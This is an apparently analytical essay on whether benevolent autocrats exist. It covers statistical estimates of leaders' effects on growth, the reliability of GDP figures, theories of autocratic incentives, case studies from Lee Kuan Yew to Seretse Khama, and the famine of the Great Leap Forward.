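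For countries outside the established democracies, Easterly and Pennings estimated L at 1.35 points and N at about 5. Squaring these gives 1.82 and 25. After six years in office, the noise term is 25 ÷ 6 = 4.17, so the weight is 1.82 ÷ (1.82 + 4.17), or about 0.3. After thirty years, the noise term falls to 0.83 and the weight is about 0.7. The full formula also includes a term for uncertainty about the country's underlying growth and uses a separate noise figure for each country.

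The typical error of the estimate is L × √(1 − weight). Easterly and Pennings count a ruler's effect as detectable if zero lies outside the range of about two errors either side of the estimate. The simplified formula then gives the gap in growth that a ruler would need:

| Years in office | Weight on the ruler's own record | Gap from expected growth needed for detection (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
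| 3 | 0.18 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 2.2 |

Easterly and Pennings also ran simulations in which they knew each ruler's true effect. Estimating that effect from the ruler's raw average growth, as most people do, gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming that all rulers were identical gave an error of 1.5 points, and shrinkage, the best available method, gave 1.3. Shrinkage was therefore only slightly more accurate than ignoring the rulers' growth records.

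### The 44 rulers who stand out

*Leader Value Added* covers 646 leaders who held office for at least three years, entirely within the period of the growth data, 1951 to 2014. Only 44 had a detectable effect on growth, 26 good and 18 bad. For the other 602, or 93%, the data cannot show whether they helped or harmed growth.

Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore is on the good list. Income per person grew by 6.26% a year over his 30 years in the data. After adjusting for fast growth across much of Asia and Singapore's strong growth under other leaders, about 3.0 points remain. Multiplying that by 0.71, Singapore's weight for a reign that long, gives an estimated effect of 2.11 points a year. The standard error is 0.73, so the likely range is 0.7 to 3.5 points. The evidence that he was good for growth is strong, but his estimated effect is about a third of Singapore's growth rate during his rule.

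Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire is on the bad list. Rizio and Skali, who use him as their main example of a ruinous autocrat, put his personal fortune at around $5 billion. Income per person shrank by 3.20% a year for 31 years, a total fall of almost two thirds. Adjusting for region and country barely changed the gap, which stayed at about −3.2 points. With a weight of 0.61, the estimated effect is −1.98 and the error is 0.84, which gives a range of −3.6 to −0.3. Because the range reaches almost to zero, growth data alone can't rule out that Mobutu himself made only a small difference.

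Seretse Khama of Botswana, an elected president, has the largest positive estimate, 3.25 points a year. Easterly and Pennings place him outside the established democracies because they classify whole countries by average Polity score over the entire period, with a cutoff of 7.5. The same rule also puts Ferenc Gyurcsány of Hungary and Fernando Collor de Mello of Brazil outside that group, although both governed after competitive elections, and both are on the bad list. Leaving out the established democracies gives 15 good rulers and 13 bad ones among about 470, but those 470 include elected leaders as well as autocrats.

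Deng Xiaoping isn't on the list. He has no detectable effect, because growth in China was very erratic and most other Chinese leaders in the data also had high growth. Goukouni Oueddei isn't on it either, even though income in Chad fell by about 16% a year during his three years in power, because large swings are normal in Chad's figures.

Other leaders are on the lists for reasons that have little to do with their talents. Four of the 26 good leaders are Japanese prime ministers from the post-war boom. Growth under Junichiro Koizumi looked poor by comparison, and he is on the bad list. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are also on the bad list, partly because the study groups the United States with Europe, which was growing very fast at the time.

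### Why the two counts disagree about bad rulers

Rizio and Skali found twice as many autocrats who were bad for growth as autocrats who were good for it. In *Leader Value Added*, leaders who were good for growth slightly outnumber those who were bad for it outside the established democracies, at roughly 3.2% and 2.8%.

The results differ mainly because the studies use different baselines. If every dictator in a country managed 1% growth while democracies elsewhere averaged 2%, Rizio and Skali would count the shortfall against each dictator. Easterly and Pennings would attribute much of it to the country or its region, because each dictator did about as well as the others. Their method, like Jones and Olken's, therefore mostly misses harm common to all of a country's autocrats. They also assume that leaders' effects average out to zero, so their method is unlikely to find a large surplus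 of bad rulers.

The choice of baseline can also tilt the result towards good rulers. When Easterly and Pennings instead compared every leader with a flat 2% growth rate, the share with a detectable effect on growth rose slightly to 7.7%, and a larger proportion of them were good. Many of the good ones had governed in Europe or Asia during long booms.

Rizio and Skali also use raw averages without shrinkage and assume that growth is equally noisy everywhere, whereas *Leader Value Added* finds that yearly noise is nearly twice as large outside the established democracies (5.0 points against 2.6). Assuming too little noise for volatile countries makes lucky rulers look good and unlucky ones look bad, so it probably inflates both of Rizio and Skali's counts. Their sample also includes two-year reigns and goes back through both world wars and the Depression, while *Leader Value Added* starts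 in 1951 and requires three years in office.

A rough calculation suggests that the baseline alone could produce some of the surplus of bad rulers. Suppose all autocrats were identical, each with expected growth 0.8 points below the democratic baseline (the average gap Rizio and Skali found), nine years in office (about the average for an autocrat), and random yearly variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. A nine-year average would then have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Luck would make about 7% of these rulers look growth-negative and fewer than 1% look growth-positive.

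The actual figure for growth-negative autocrats was 6.8%. Slower growth under autocrats in general, which may or may not have been their fault, is enough to explain that figure without a group of exceptionally bad rulers. If autocrats as a group lagged behind, fewer than 2.5% of them should have passed the growth-positive test by luck. Since 3.3% passed, there may have been more good ones than Rizio and Skali's benchmark allows for. They have good evidence that growth was lower under autocrats, but weaker evidence about how many individual rulers were unusually bad or good.

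### Can the figures be trusted?

Both counts depend on official statistics, which governments can falsify. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of night-time light. Countries generally get brighter as they get richer, so a given increase in light should go with a similar increase in reported GDP everywhere. In autocracies the reported increase was larger, even after he allowed for many other differences between countries. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

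The people who collect the numbers can have a strong incentive to lie. The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *How much should we trust the dictators GDP growth estimates*, describes an extreme case in which the Soviet government executed the organisers of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. In an earlier draft of the published study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez (2017) found more exaggeration in years of low growth, before elections and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid. An automated re-run of the published study's code, posted as *Martinez (2022)*, reproduced the one coefficient it tested, but it checked only the computing, not the reasoning.

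If autocrats exaggerate most when times are bad, then official figures hide some growth-negative autocrats and overstate growth under some growth-positive ones. Rizio and Skali's 6.8% for growth-negative autocrats would be too low, and their 3.3% for growth-positive ones too high. Easterly and Pennings compare a country's rulers partly with one another, so their count should be less affected where those rulers all exaggerated to a similar degree.

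Honest statisticians can also be badly wrong. The forum essay *How much should we trust developing country GDP* notes that Nigeria's reported GDP rose by 89% when its government revised the figures in 2013, and Ghana's rose by 60% in a similar revision in 2010.

The choice of dataset matters even when nobody has cheated. When Easterly and Pennings used an older release of the same international income data, the share of leaders with a detectable effect fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, and some of the names changed. Their 2017 draft also cites Johnson and colleagues (2013), who repeated Jones and Olken's study of leaders' deaths with the next release of the same data. They found the effect among democratic leaders and not among autocrats, the reverse of the published result. The idea that a country's growth depends more on its ruler under autocracy is therefore much less secure than the original study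 suggests.

### What the counts leave out

More than nine in ten rulers in these studies had no detectable harmful effect on growth, but a ruler can do a lot of harm without it being detectable. Suppose a dictator cut growth by three points a year for six years, leaving his country about a sixth poorer than it would have been. With the inputs used in the table above, the chance of detecting his effect would be about one in fifty. If he kept it up for thirty years, the chance would be about four in five. Most rulers don't last that long, so the 602 leaders without a detectable effect must include many who did harm and many who did good, and nobody can tell which are which from growth data.

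Good growth is not evidence of good intentions either. Rizio and Skali note that growth figures can't distinguish a benevolent autocrat from one who owns so much of the economy that he profits when it grows, so they treat their count as an upper limit on the number of benevolent autocrats. That limit holds only if benevolent autocrats raise growth. The count would miss a kind ruler who closed dangerous mines even though it made the country poorer. As a partial check, they also looked at public spending. They found that 3.8% of autocrats spent significantly more on education than the baseline, no more than chance would produce, while 9.3% spent significantly less.

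The list of 26 good leaders includes several whom few people would want to copy. Georgios Papadopoulos led the Greek military junta, and Emílio Médici was president of Brazil in the harshest years of its dictatorship. Chun Doo Hwan of South Korea, whose troops killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980, ranks ninth. On the bad list, Lon Nol of Cambodia has the second-worst estimate. Pol Pot, whose forces overthrew Lon Nol and whose government then killed well over a million people, is not on that list. Mao can't be on either list, because he took power before the data begin.

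Easterly and Pennings dropped every year in which a country's income per person rose or fell by more than 40%, since a few extreme values can swamp the results. This is standard practice and removed only 0.2% of the observations, but it left out some of the worst events. Rwanda in 1994, during the genocide, was among the largest outliers dropped.

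## The case for the benevolent autocrat, and its best examples

The growth data showed few rulers who clearly helped their countries, but belief in benevolent autocrats has always rested less on such data than on a few examples. Admirers nearly always cite Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, Park Chung-hee of South Korea and Deng Xiaoping of China, and have more recently added Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Their countries grew quickly, and the usual explanation is that nobody could block their decisions. The economist Gary Becker, whom Easterly quotes, wrote that visionary leaders accomplish more in autocracies because they "need not heed legislative, judicial, or media constraints". Becker added that the same freedom lets a misguided ruler do major damage.

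### Why an autocrat might govern better

The case for the benevolent autocrat rests partly on complaints about democracy. Rizio and Skali trace one of them to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1968 that a country can invest more only by consuming less now, which people resent. An autocrat can impose that sacrifice even when voters would refuse it. Elected governments may also change course whenever public opinion does, or print money to pay for popular policies. One account of Brazil in the 1950s and 1960s blames its inflation on governments that could not risk upsetting the workers who had elected them.

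The other complaint about democracies is that they give in to lobbies. An industry that wants a tariff will organise to get it, while the millions of people who would each pay a little more for their shirts will not organise against it. An autocrat who owes the industry nothing can ignore it. Rizio and Skali call this a "relatively heroic assumption", and an autocrat who depends on generals or landowners has lobbies of his own. They describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which rule by the owners of big businesses can outperform democracy for a while because taxes are lower, but later falls behind because the owners use their power to keep out newer and better firms.

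None of this gives an autocrat a reason to care how the country does. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, gave a reason that applies even to a thief. He had been reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also defeated a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng. A bandit who is passing through takes everything he can. One who settles down and keeps other thieves out gets more by taking a share every year, because people plant more when they can keep part of the harvest. He also gains from order and roads, which raise the income he taxes. Olson called him a stationary bandit with an "encompassing interest", a stake in the whole economy large enough that damaging it hurts him too.

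The size of the stake determines how much damage someone is willing to do. A person who receives a share s of national income loses s dollars whenever national income falls by a dollar, so it pays him to take one more dollar until doing so costs the country 1/s dollars. Olson's examples give these limits:

| Who decides | Share of national income | Cost to the country at which taking another dollar stops paying |
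|---|---|---|
| A lobby | 1% | $100 |
| An autocrat who takes a third of income in tax | 33% | $3 |
| An autocrat who takes half | 50% | $2 |
| A majority that earns 60% of income and takes another 20% through taxes | 80% | $1.25 |

This is a precise version of the case against lobbies. An autocrat looks much better than a lobby, but a democratic majority looks better still, because its members earn their living in the economy they tax.

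Olson's settled bandit takes less than a plunderer would, but he still raises taxes until any further rise would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. He also builds too little. Suppose he takes a third of national income, and a road costing $1 million would add $2 million to it. His share of the gain is about $670,000, so he doesn't build the road, although a benevolent ruler would.

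An autocrat's behaviour also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. If a factory is worth $10 million and pays $1 million a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last thirty years gains more by taxing it, while one who expects to last five gains more by seizing it. Olson thought that because investors know this, an autocrat's promises could never be completely credible. He expected fast growth under a dictator with good policies to last for only "one or two dictators".

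Long tenure doesn't reliably produce the restraint that Olson's theory predicts. Mobutu ruled Zaire for 32 years. Rizio and Skali report that he frequently nationalised foreign firms, that his relatives took $71 million from the national bank in 1977 alone, and that inflation reached 7,000% a year. Olson could reply that Mobutu never felt secure, which may be true, but this makes the theory hard to test because researchers can observe a ruler's tenure but not how long he expected it to last.

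Gilson and Milhaupt (2010) are more optimistic about a dictator's promises in *Economically Benevolent Dictators*. To grow, a poor country has to move from trade among people who know each other to trade among strangers, who need some assurance that the other side will keep its word. Development agencies have long assumed that this takes impartial courts. Gilson and Milhaupt studied Chile under Augusto Pinochet, South Korea under Park, and China under Deng and his successors, and concluded that each regime found other ways to commit itself to growth. They argue that a dictator who wants growth may be better placed than a weak democracy to assure investors that they will not lose their investment to people seeking favours from the state.

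In The New York Times' *He Made His Country Rich, but Something Has Gone Wrong* (2023), Gilson accepts that established democracies do better than autocracies overall. He claims only that the handful of autocrats who cared more about growth than about their Swiss bank accounts did better than fledgling democracies. He and Milhaupt chose three countries because they had succeeded, which is a reasonable way to find out how growth happened there but can't show how often a dictator who wants growth achieves it. The word "economically" in their title is also an important qualification, because Pinochet's government killed more than 3,000 people.

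### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill replied to this case by first imagining a despot who passed good laws, appointed the best people and kept taxes low and fair. To do this, Mill argued, the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, with correct and detailed information about every branch of government in every district, and he would have only twenty-four hours in the day. Otherwise, he would have to find honest officials and the much rarer people who could be trusted to supervise them. An emulated person who thought quickly and ran in many copies might come closer to being all-seeing than any king, but false reports could still mislead them.

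Mill granted this too, but objected to the result, in which one man "of superhuman mental activity" manages the affairs of a passive people. People rarely think hard about questions they cannot influence. Mill believed their moral capacities would shrink as well, because somebody who can do nothing for his country stops caring about it. He thought a good despotism in an advanced country was worse than a bad one, since it did more to weaken people's will to resist. He believed the mild rule of Augustus had prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius.

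A despot could try to avoid this by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Mill answers that public opinion would sooner or later turn against something the despot wanted. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king whom nobody could dismiss. If he refused, he would have to suppress the opinion he had allowed to form, or face a permanent conflict with his people. Until then, everyone would know that he could take back their freedom at any time.

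Mill's prediction about passivity has not held up well everywhere. South Korea and Taiwan spent decades under autocrats and then became lively democracies. They better fit his argument, in the same chapter, that any real education makes people want control over their own lives, so a despot who educates his subjects creates a demand for his own removal. His remark that ninety-nine despots create abuses for every one who reforms them was rhetoric, and the counts of growth-positive and growth-negative autocrats are nowhere near that ratio.

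Mill also made exceptions. He accepted a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency if the dictator used all his power to remove obstacles to freedom, as Solon had done in Athens. Elsewhere he defended despotism over peoples he considered barbarous, as long as it aimed to improve them and succeeded. People who defend Park or Kagame on the grounds that their countries were poor and unstable make a similar exception. They face the question Mill left open of who decides when the improvement is complete.

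### Backers who can remove the ruler

In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) argued that a group of insiders who can remove the ruler, such as a politburo or the senior officers of an army, could make even a selfish ruler govern well without elections. Political scientists call this group the selectorate.

Their model has two groups of citizens, and the ruler belongs to the dominant one. He divides the state's revenue between the groups and always favours his own. He also decides whether to follow a policy that benefits everyone. A good ruler always follows it, but a bad one may prefer a bribe for doing the opposite. The insiders, who belong to the ruler's group, then see how things have turned out and decide whether to replace him. The danger is that the other group will take power during the change. They remove a ruler who has governed badly only if

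(1 − p) × D < q × B

where p is the probability that their group keeps power after removing him, D is the revenue they would lose if it did not, q is the chance that the next ruler is good, and B is the benefit of the good policy.

If D is 20, B is 10, and one candidate in five is good, the right-hand side is 2, and the insiders will act only if they are more than 90% sure of keeping power. If they owe their position to the ruler personally, p is close to zero and they will keep him however badly he governs, so a bad ruler will always take the bribe. If p is high, a bad ruler has to weigh the bribe against losing his job, and will often choose the good policy even though he cares nothing for the public.

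Besley and Kudamatsu also considered a ruler who can fight back. If he can easily repress or bribe the insiders, they no longer discipline him, and bribery costs less when there are only a few of them. They expected this kind of autocracy, even at its best, to do worse than a democracy whose voters reward good policy, but better than a democracy so divided that people vote for their own group whatever it does.

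They then identified successful autocracies by fixed rules instead of reputation. Among regimes that lasted at least five years, 35 autocracies grew faster than 80% of all regimes, democracies included. They also measured health and schooling, and formed a core group of autocracies that had done well in at least two of the three areas. The core group includes China, South Korea, Brazil, Portugal, Cuba and Romania. Singapore is on the growth list but not in the core group.

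The model implies that successful autocracies should change rulers more often. The chance of a change in a given year was 13% in economically successful autocracies, 7% in other autocracies and 26% in democracies. Besley and Kudamatsu acknowledge that this is a correlation, and it disappeared when they measured success by health, schooling or membership of the core group.

Romania illustrates the mechanism. In 1956 two members of the Politburo openly challenged the party leader, and in the following years the country did well on all three measures. The leader's successor, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gradually took personal control of the party, with his wife as second in command and his son as heir apparent. By the 1980s nobody in the party could stop his ruinous economic policies. In Guinea, party leaders were supposed to choose a new president when Ahmed Sékou Touré died in March 1984, but young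 officers overthrew them about a week later. Besley and Kudamatsu infer that the party leaders had always depended on Touré and would not have dared to remove him.

Spain does not fit, because Besley and Kudamatsu found no group that could discipline Francisco Franco. Yet when his policy of economic self-sufficiency was failing in the 1950s, he accepted a plan to abandon it, against his own ideology. They suggest that strikes and student protests may have pushed him, or that he may have been a "good" ruler in the model's narrow sense. Franco is therefore better evidence than most of the usual examples that a ruler may choose sound economic policies even when nobody in his regime can remove him. He had also executed many thousands of his opponents after winning a civil war.

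### Lee Kuan Yew

Lee became prime minister of Singapore in 1959, while it was still a British territory, after his People's Action Party won an election. He could easily have lost the job in 1961, when the party's left wing broke away and reduced his government's majority in the assembly to one. In February 1963 a security council of British, Malayan and Singaporean officials ordered the arrest of more than a hundred left-wing politicians and trade unionists, whom the authorities held without trial. The opposition never recovered, and from 1968 to 1981 Lee's party held every seat in parliament. Elections continued, though on terms that favoured the government, and Lee worked with strong colleagues in a party that could survive without him.

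Income per person in Singapore rose about sixfold while Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister. His government moved most of the population into public housing and made official corruption rare. But the state could force landowners to sell cheaply, and workers lost most of their power to strike. Political prisoners suffered most, including Chia Thye Poh, an opposition politician who was arrested in 1966 and detained for 23 years without trial. Lee handed over to Goh Chok Tong in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet until 2011. Lee's son was prime minister from 2004 to 2024, and their party still governs.

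### Park Chung-hee

Park took power in a military coup in 1961. He then won three presidential elections, the last in 1971 by a narrow margin over the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung. According to Besley and Kudamatsu, Park was hurt that years of effort against poverty had earned him so little and asked, "[D]o I deserve only this margin". In 1972 he abolished direct presidential elections and gave the choice to an electoral college, which specialists on Korea appear to regard as a rubber stamp.

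Park is a fair example of a ruler with near-unchecked power from 1972. He repeatedly purged the heads of the KCIA, his secret police. Besley and Kudamatsu found little evidence that anyone inside the regime could credibly threaten to remove him. A former KCIA director said that Park feared only Kim and the United States Congress.

Under Park, South Korea went from a poor farming country to an industrial exporter. Besley and Kudamatsu rate 1973 to 1981 as the regime's most successful phase, but the period from 1963 to 1972, when Park still had to face voters, also qualifies for their core group if it counts as autocracy. The economy was already growing fast in that earlier period, so his success is weak evidence that growth required freeing him from elections.

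Workers paid for part of it, because the government held down wages. People the regime accused of subversion suffered too. In 1975 it hanged eight men within a day of their final sentence. A South Korean court cleared them 32 years later. In October 1979 the head of the KCIA shot Park dead, and within a year another general, Chun Doo-hwan, was president. South Koreans regained direct presidential elections in 1987 and elected Kim Dae-jung ten years later.

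### Deng Xiaoping

Deng never held the top title. The Communist Party purged him twice in Mao's last decade and brought him back in 1977. Over the next few years, power passed from Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, to Deng, apparently because members of the Politburo, the party's committee of about twenty leaders, disliked Hua's attempt to continue Mao's policies.

Besley and Kudamatsu treat the Politburo as the group that could remove a leader, and note that it later removed two party chiefs, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. They admit that it is hard to tell whether the Politburo ever disciplined Deng. Hu and Zhao were Deng's protégés, and he had turned against both, so their removal may show his power more than the Politburo's. Resistance from other party veterans is better evidence that his power had limits. Chen Yun, in particular, slowed his market reforms more than once.

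Hundreds of millions of people have escaped extreme poverty since China's reforms began. Deng deserves much of the credit, but not all. Some villagers in Anhui province secretly divided up their collective's land in 1978, before the leadership approved household farming. Besley and Kudamatsu also found that, relative to its income, China's results in health and schooling were less impressive after Mao's death than before.

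Officials forced women to have abortions or sterilisations under the one-child policy. In June 1989 the army killed hundreds of people in Beijing, possibly thousands, to end the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Power later passed to Jiang Zemin and then in 2002 to Hu Jintao, although Jiang reportedly wanted to stay. The party seemed able to replace its leaders on schedule. Blattman and colleagues now say Xi Jinping has systematically removed the institutional checks and balances on his power.

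### Paul Kagame and the poverty figures

Kagame commanded the rebel army that defeated the government responsible for the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. He has been the country's most powerful man since then, and became president in 2000. Official results gave him 99% of the vote in 2017 and again in 2024. A constitutional change in 2015 allows him to stay until 2034. His predecessor as president went to prison, and a former intelligence chief who had turned against him was found strangled in a South African hotel. In June 2025 the authorities arrested Victoire Ingabire, an opposition leader who had already spent eight years in prison. Foreign donors are probably the strongest remaining check on him, since they can cut aid, but they have done so only occasionally.

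Household surveys show that deaths among Rwandan children under five fell by about three quarters between 2000 and 2020. Researchers have argued much more about poverty. Official surveys put the share of Rwandans in poverty at 44.9% in 2010–11 and 39.1% in 2013–14, but the political scientist Filip Reyntjens objected that statisticians had changed how they set the poverty line, and that poverty had risen under the old method.

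Much of the disagreement is about prices. A family whose spending rose by 20% between two surveys is better off if the prices of what it buys rose by 15%, but poorer if they rose by 25%. Critics thought the official calculation used too low a figure for inflation, which would make many families look better off than they were. The Financial Times analysed the survey data in 2019 and agreed with the critics, while the World Bank stood by the official trend. In 2025 the national statistics institute reported a much larger fall in poverty, from 39.8% in 2017 to 27.4% in 2024, using another new method and a recalculated figure for 2017.

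Poverty may well have fallen over the whole period. But the government bases its claim to legitimacy on development and imprisons its critics, so the doubts about autocrats' growth figures apply to its poverty figures too.

Rwanda's growth figures don't measure the harm that some of Kagame's policies have done to Congolese civilians. In early 2025 the rebel group M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in eastern Congo, and United Nations investigators reported that thousands of Rwandan soldiers were supporting it. Rwanda denies this. Kagame and Congo's president signed a peace agreement in Washington in December 2025, but within days M23 took another city, Uvira.

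### Seretse Khama, who had to win elections

Khama was heir to the chieftaincy of the largest kingdom in what is now Botswana. Britain exiled him in 1950 after he married a white Englishwoman, and he returned six years later after giving up his claim. His party won the country's first general election in 1965, and he became president at independence in 1966. Voters, parliament and the courts could all have stopped him. He held elections on schedule, and opposition parties won seats in every one.

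Botswana was among the poorest countries in the world at independence, and soon afterwards prospectors found diamonds. The richest early find was in the territory of Khama's own people, but his government had made minerals the property of the nation. The government spent much of the revenue on schools, clinics and roads. *Leader Value Added* estimates that Khama had a larger effect on growth than Lee did.

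He had more luck than the other four, because few governments find that much wealth so early, but many governments with similar luck wasted it or fought over it. The gains were also uneven. A 1975 land policy let owners of large herds fence off grazing land that poorer people had shared. Khama died in office in 1980 and his vice-president succeeded him peacefully. His party kept winning elections until 2024, when it lost and handed over power. His record shows that a poor country could have a very successful leader without giving him near-unchecked power, though it doesn't prove that elections cause growth.

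### How many were really unchecked?

Of the four autocrats, only Park after 1972 and Kagame come close to unchecked power. Lee had a party and real, if unfair, elections, and Deng had powerful colleagues who could obstruct him. Blattman and colleagues argue more generally that famous episodes of growth without democracy, from Britain's industrial revolution to the boom decades in China, Singapore and Thailand, had some institutional limit on power, such as a ruling party or a legislature that could check the monarch.

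An admirer could reply that these limits had little force in practice, since Lee's party never tried to remove him after 1961 and Deng usually got his way in the end. But a committee may never remove its leader because it is powerless, or because the threat of removal keeps him governing well. Both are possible in Besley and Kudamatsu's model, and an outsider can't tell them apart until the leader governs badly. Even if the admirer is right, Lee and Deng still had to persuade capable colleagues who had their own standing in the party.

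Successful phases also tend to be parts of longer reigns. When Besley and Kudamatsu counted by individual ruler instead of by type of regime, Chile and Cuba dropped off their list, because Pinochet and Fidel Castro did worse in the rest of their time in power. Someone who judged either man during his successful phase would have thought better of him than his whole record deserves.

### Choosing the examples afterwards

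Easterly argues that common errors of reasoning would make people believe in benevolent autocrats even if none existed. One is to mistake the chance that a successful country is an autocracy for the chance that an autocracy succeeds. He points out that almost all the successes in a 2008 World Bank-sponsored report on fast-growing countries were autocracies. Most autocracies never grew like that, though, as Rizio and Skali's ranking of leaders showed. Another error is to credit the leader with whatever happened while he was in charge.

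A fairer test would use rulers chosen before the results were in. In the late 1990s American officials praised a "new generation" of African leaders who seemed disciplined, serious about development and different from the dictators before them. The four most often named were Kagame, Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, Meles Zenawi of Ethiopia and Isaias Afwerki of Eritrea.

Ethiopia grew quickly under Meles, but his security forces killed nearly 200 people in protests after the 2005 election. Museveni's Uganda grew too, and he had the constitution changed twice so that he could stay in power. Isaias never held a national election. He and Meles went to war in 1998 over their countries' border, and tens of thousands of people died. Isaias later closed the private newspapers and kept much of the population in military service for years. Meles died in office in 2012, and the other three were still in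 power in 2025.

Four leaders are too few to estimate a rate from, and the officials who praised them had diplomatic reasons to be generous. But those officials had met the men and still could not tell Isaias from the others. A committee choosing one person to emulate would have to make the same kind of judgement, also without knowing how the choice would turn out.

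## Mass killing, famine and war under unchecked rulers

The growth studies treat a ruler who cuts income by two or three points a year as a bad case, but some rulers have caused millions of deaths. A few episodes account for most of the total. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) lists 37 campaigns since 1955 in which a government, or a rival for power in a civil war, set out to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. The midpoints of Harff's estimates add up to about 14 million deaths. Four campaigns, in Cambodia, East Pakistan (now Bangladesh), southern Sudan and Afghanistan, account for about 60% of them, and the 18 smallest together account for less than 3%. Harff warns that some of the figures are little more than guesses, but the four largest campaigns' share stays near 60% at both the low and the high end of her ranges.

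Not all of these four had a single ruler behind them. Sudan's war went on under several governments, including an elected one, and Soviet troops did much of the killing in Afghanistan. The list omits the largest loss of life under a single ruler in those years, the Chinese famine, because Harff counted only deliberate attempts to destroy a group. For China in 1959 she lists 65,000 deaths, from the crushing of a revolt in Tibet. The famine then spreading through the countryside killed several hundred times as many.

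### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong wanted to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. In November 1957 he told communist leaders in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years. Two of his most senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, had slowed his investment plans in 1956 because they thought the economy could not keep up. Early in 1958 Mao attacked them for it, and in May they criticised themselves before a party congress. Outside the leadership, the party had just punished about 550,000 people as "rightists", many of them for criticisms it had invited.

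In August 1958 the Politburo set that year's steel target at double the 1957 output, with four months left to meet it. It also endorsed merging villages into people's communes, and by the end of the year almost every rural household belonged to one. The communes took over land, animals and private plots, and families ate in communal kitchens. Tens of millions of people left the fields to build dams or melt down pots and tools in backyard furnaces. Most of the metal was useless, and part of a good harvest rotted.

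Local officials competed to announce record yields because a low figure could get them branded as rightists. The government reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million. Mao and other leaders began to wonder what China would do with its supposed surplus, and in 1959 farmers sowed about 9% less land with grain.

The state based its grain demands on the harvests officials reported. In 1959 the real harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, and the state collected about 67 million, or nearly 40%, compared with about a quarter in 1957. It sold some of the grain back to villages, but it also exported more than four million tonnes, enough to feed 16 million people for a year at 250 kilograms each. When collectors could not find the grain, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding it. They searched homes and beat people, some of them to death.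 In Xinyang, a prefecture of about eight million people, roughly a million died while officials blocked the roads and intercepted letters asking for help.

Mao knew by the spring of 1959 that officials had exaggerated the harvest, and the party had begun to retreat from the Great Leap Forward. That July its leaders met at Lushan, where Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter about the Leap's failures. Mao had the letter circulated, then denounced Peng. He told the meeting that if the army sided with Peng, he would go back to the countryside and raise another. Nobody with the power to stop him took Peng's side. Peng lost his post, as did three officials who had agreed with him, and the party then condemned more than three million members and officials for similar views. Local leaders resumed the Leap, and most of the deaths came afterwards.

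The leadership retreated in November 1960, after news of Xinyang had reached Beijing. It ordered officials to take less grain and to let families have private plots again, and China started importing food. At a conference of 7,000 officials in early 1962, the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, blamed human error more than the weather. Mao accepted some responsibility and remained party chairman. That year he ended the experiments with household farming that had helped some villages recover. Household farming returned for good only under Deng. Liu and Peng both died in custody after Mao turned on his critics in the Cultural Revolution.

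Estimates of the dead in China's Great Leap Forward famine run from about 15 million to 45 million. Researchers calculate excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected in normal years. The low figures come from official registers, but many starving villages had stopped recording deaths. Demographers working back from the 1982 census found about 30 million. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng arrived at 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter, using party archives, at 45 million or more. The economist Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter had assumed too low a normal death rate. China had about 650 million people, so raising the normal rate by one death per thousand a year removes 2.6 million excess deaths over four years.

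The famine was probably not due to Mao alone. A 2015 study by Meng, Qian and Yared found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine, and that more people died in places that grew more food per head. They blame a procurement system that set quotas from past production and could not adjust when harvests fell. Another leader with the same system might have caused a famine too, as Stalin had. But Mao had pushed aside the colleagues who wanted slower growth, and at Lushan he revived the Great Leap Forward after the party had begun to retreat from it. Some measures don't classify his rule as personalist because China had a Politburo throughout.

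### Would voters have stopped it?

The economist Amartya Sen compared China with India, which was about as poor but had no famine on that scale after independence in 1947. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal had killed between two and three million people. Sen concluded that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that a government facing elections and an opposition risks losing power if it lets people starve, and that it can learn from a free press where they are starving. China's leaders in 1959 faced no such pressure and lacked this information.

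Critics of Amartya Sen's claim that functioning democracies don't have famines point to Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. A drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s may have caused around 130,000 extra deaths. Sen's defenders can answer that too few people died to call these famines, or that the democracy was not functioning, but both answers make the claim harder to test. Elections didn't protect people who couldn't vote in them, as in Bengal, whose rulers answered to a parliament in London. Democracy is also not necessary for preventing famine, since China is not a democracy and has had no famine since 1962. Sen's claim holds up better as a statement about scale, because no elected government has presided over a famine among its own voters close in size to the Chinese famine.

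Sen himself pointed out a serious weakness in the democratic record. With Jean Drèze, he calculated in 1989 that about 3.9 million fewer people would have died in India each year if it had had China's death rate. At that pace, India's extra deaths matched the toll of China's famine every eight years. China's lower death rate owed much to basic health care that the communist government spread under Mao, so a full account of his rule has to include millions of lives saved. This probably did not require an unchecked ruler, since Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala also reached low death rates on small incomes while holding competitive elections.

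### Stalin, Hitler, Pol Pot and Leopold II

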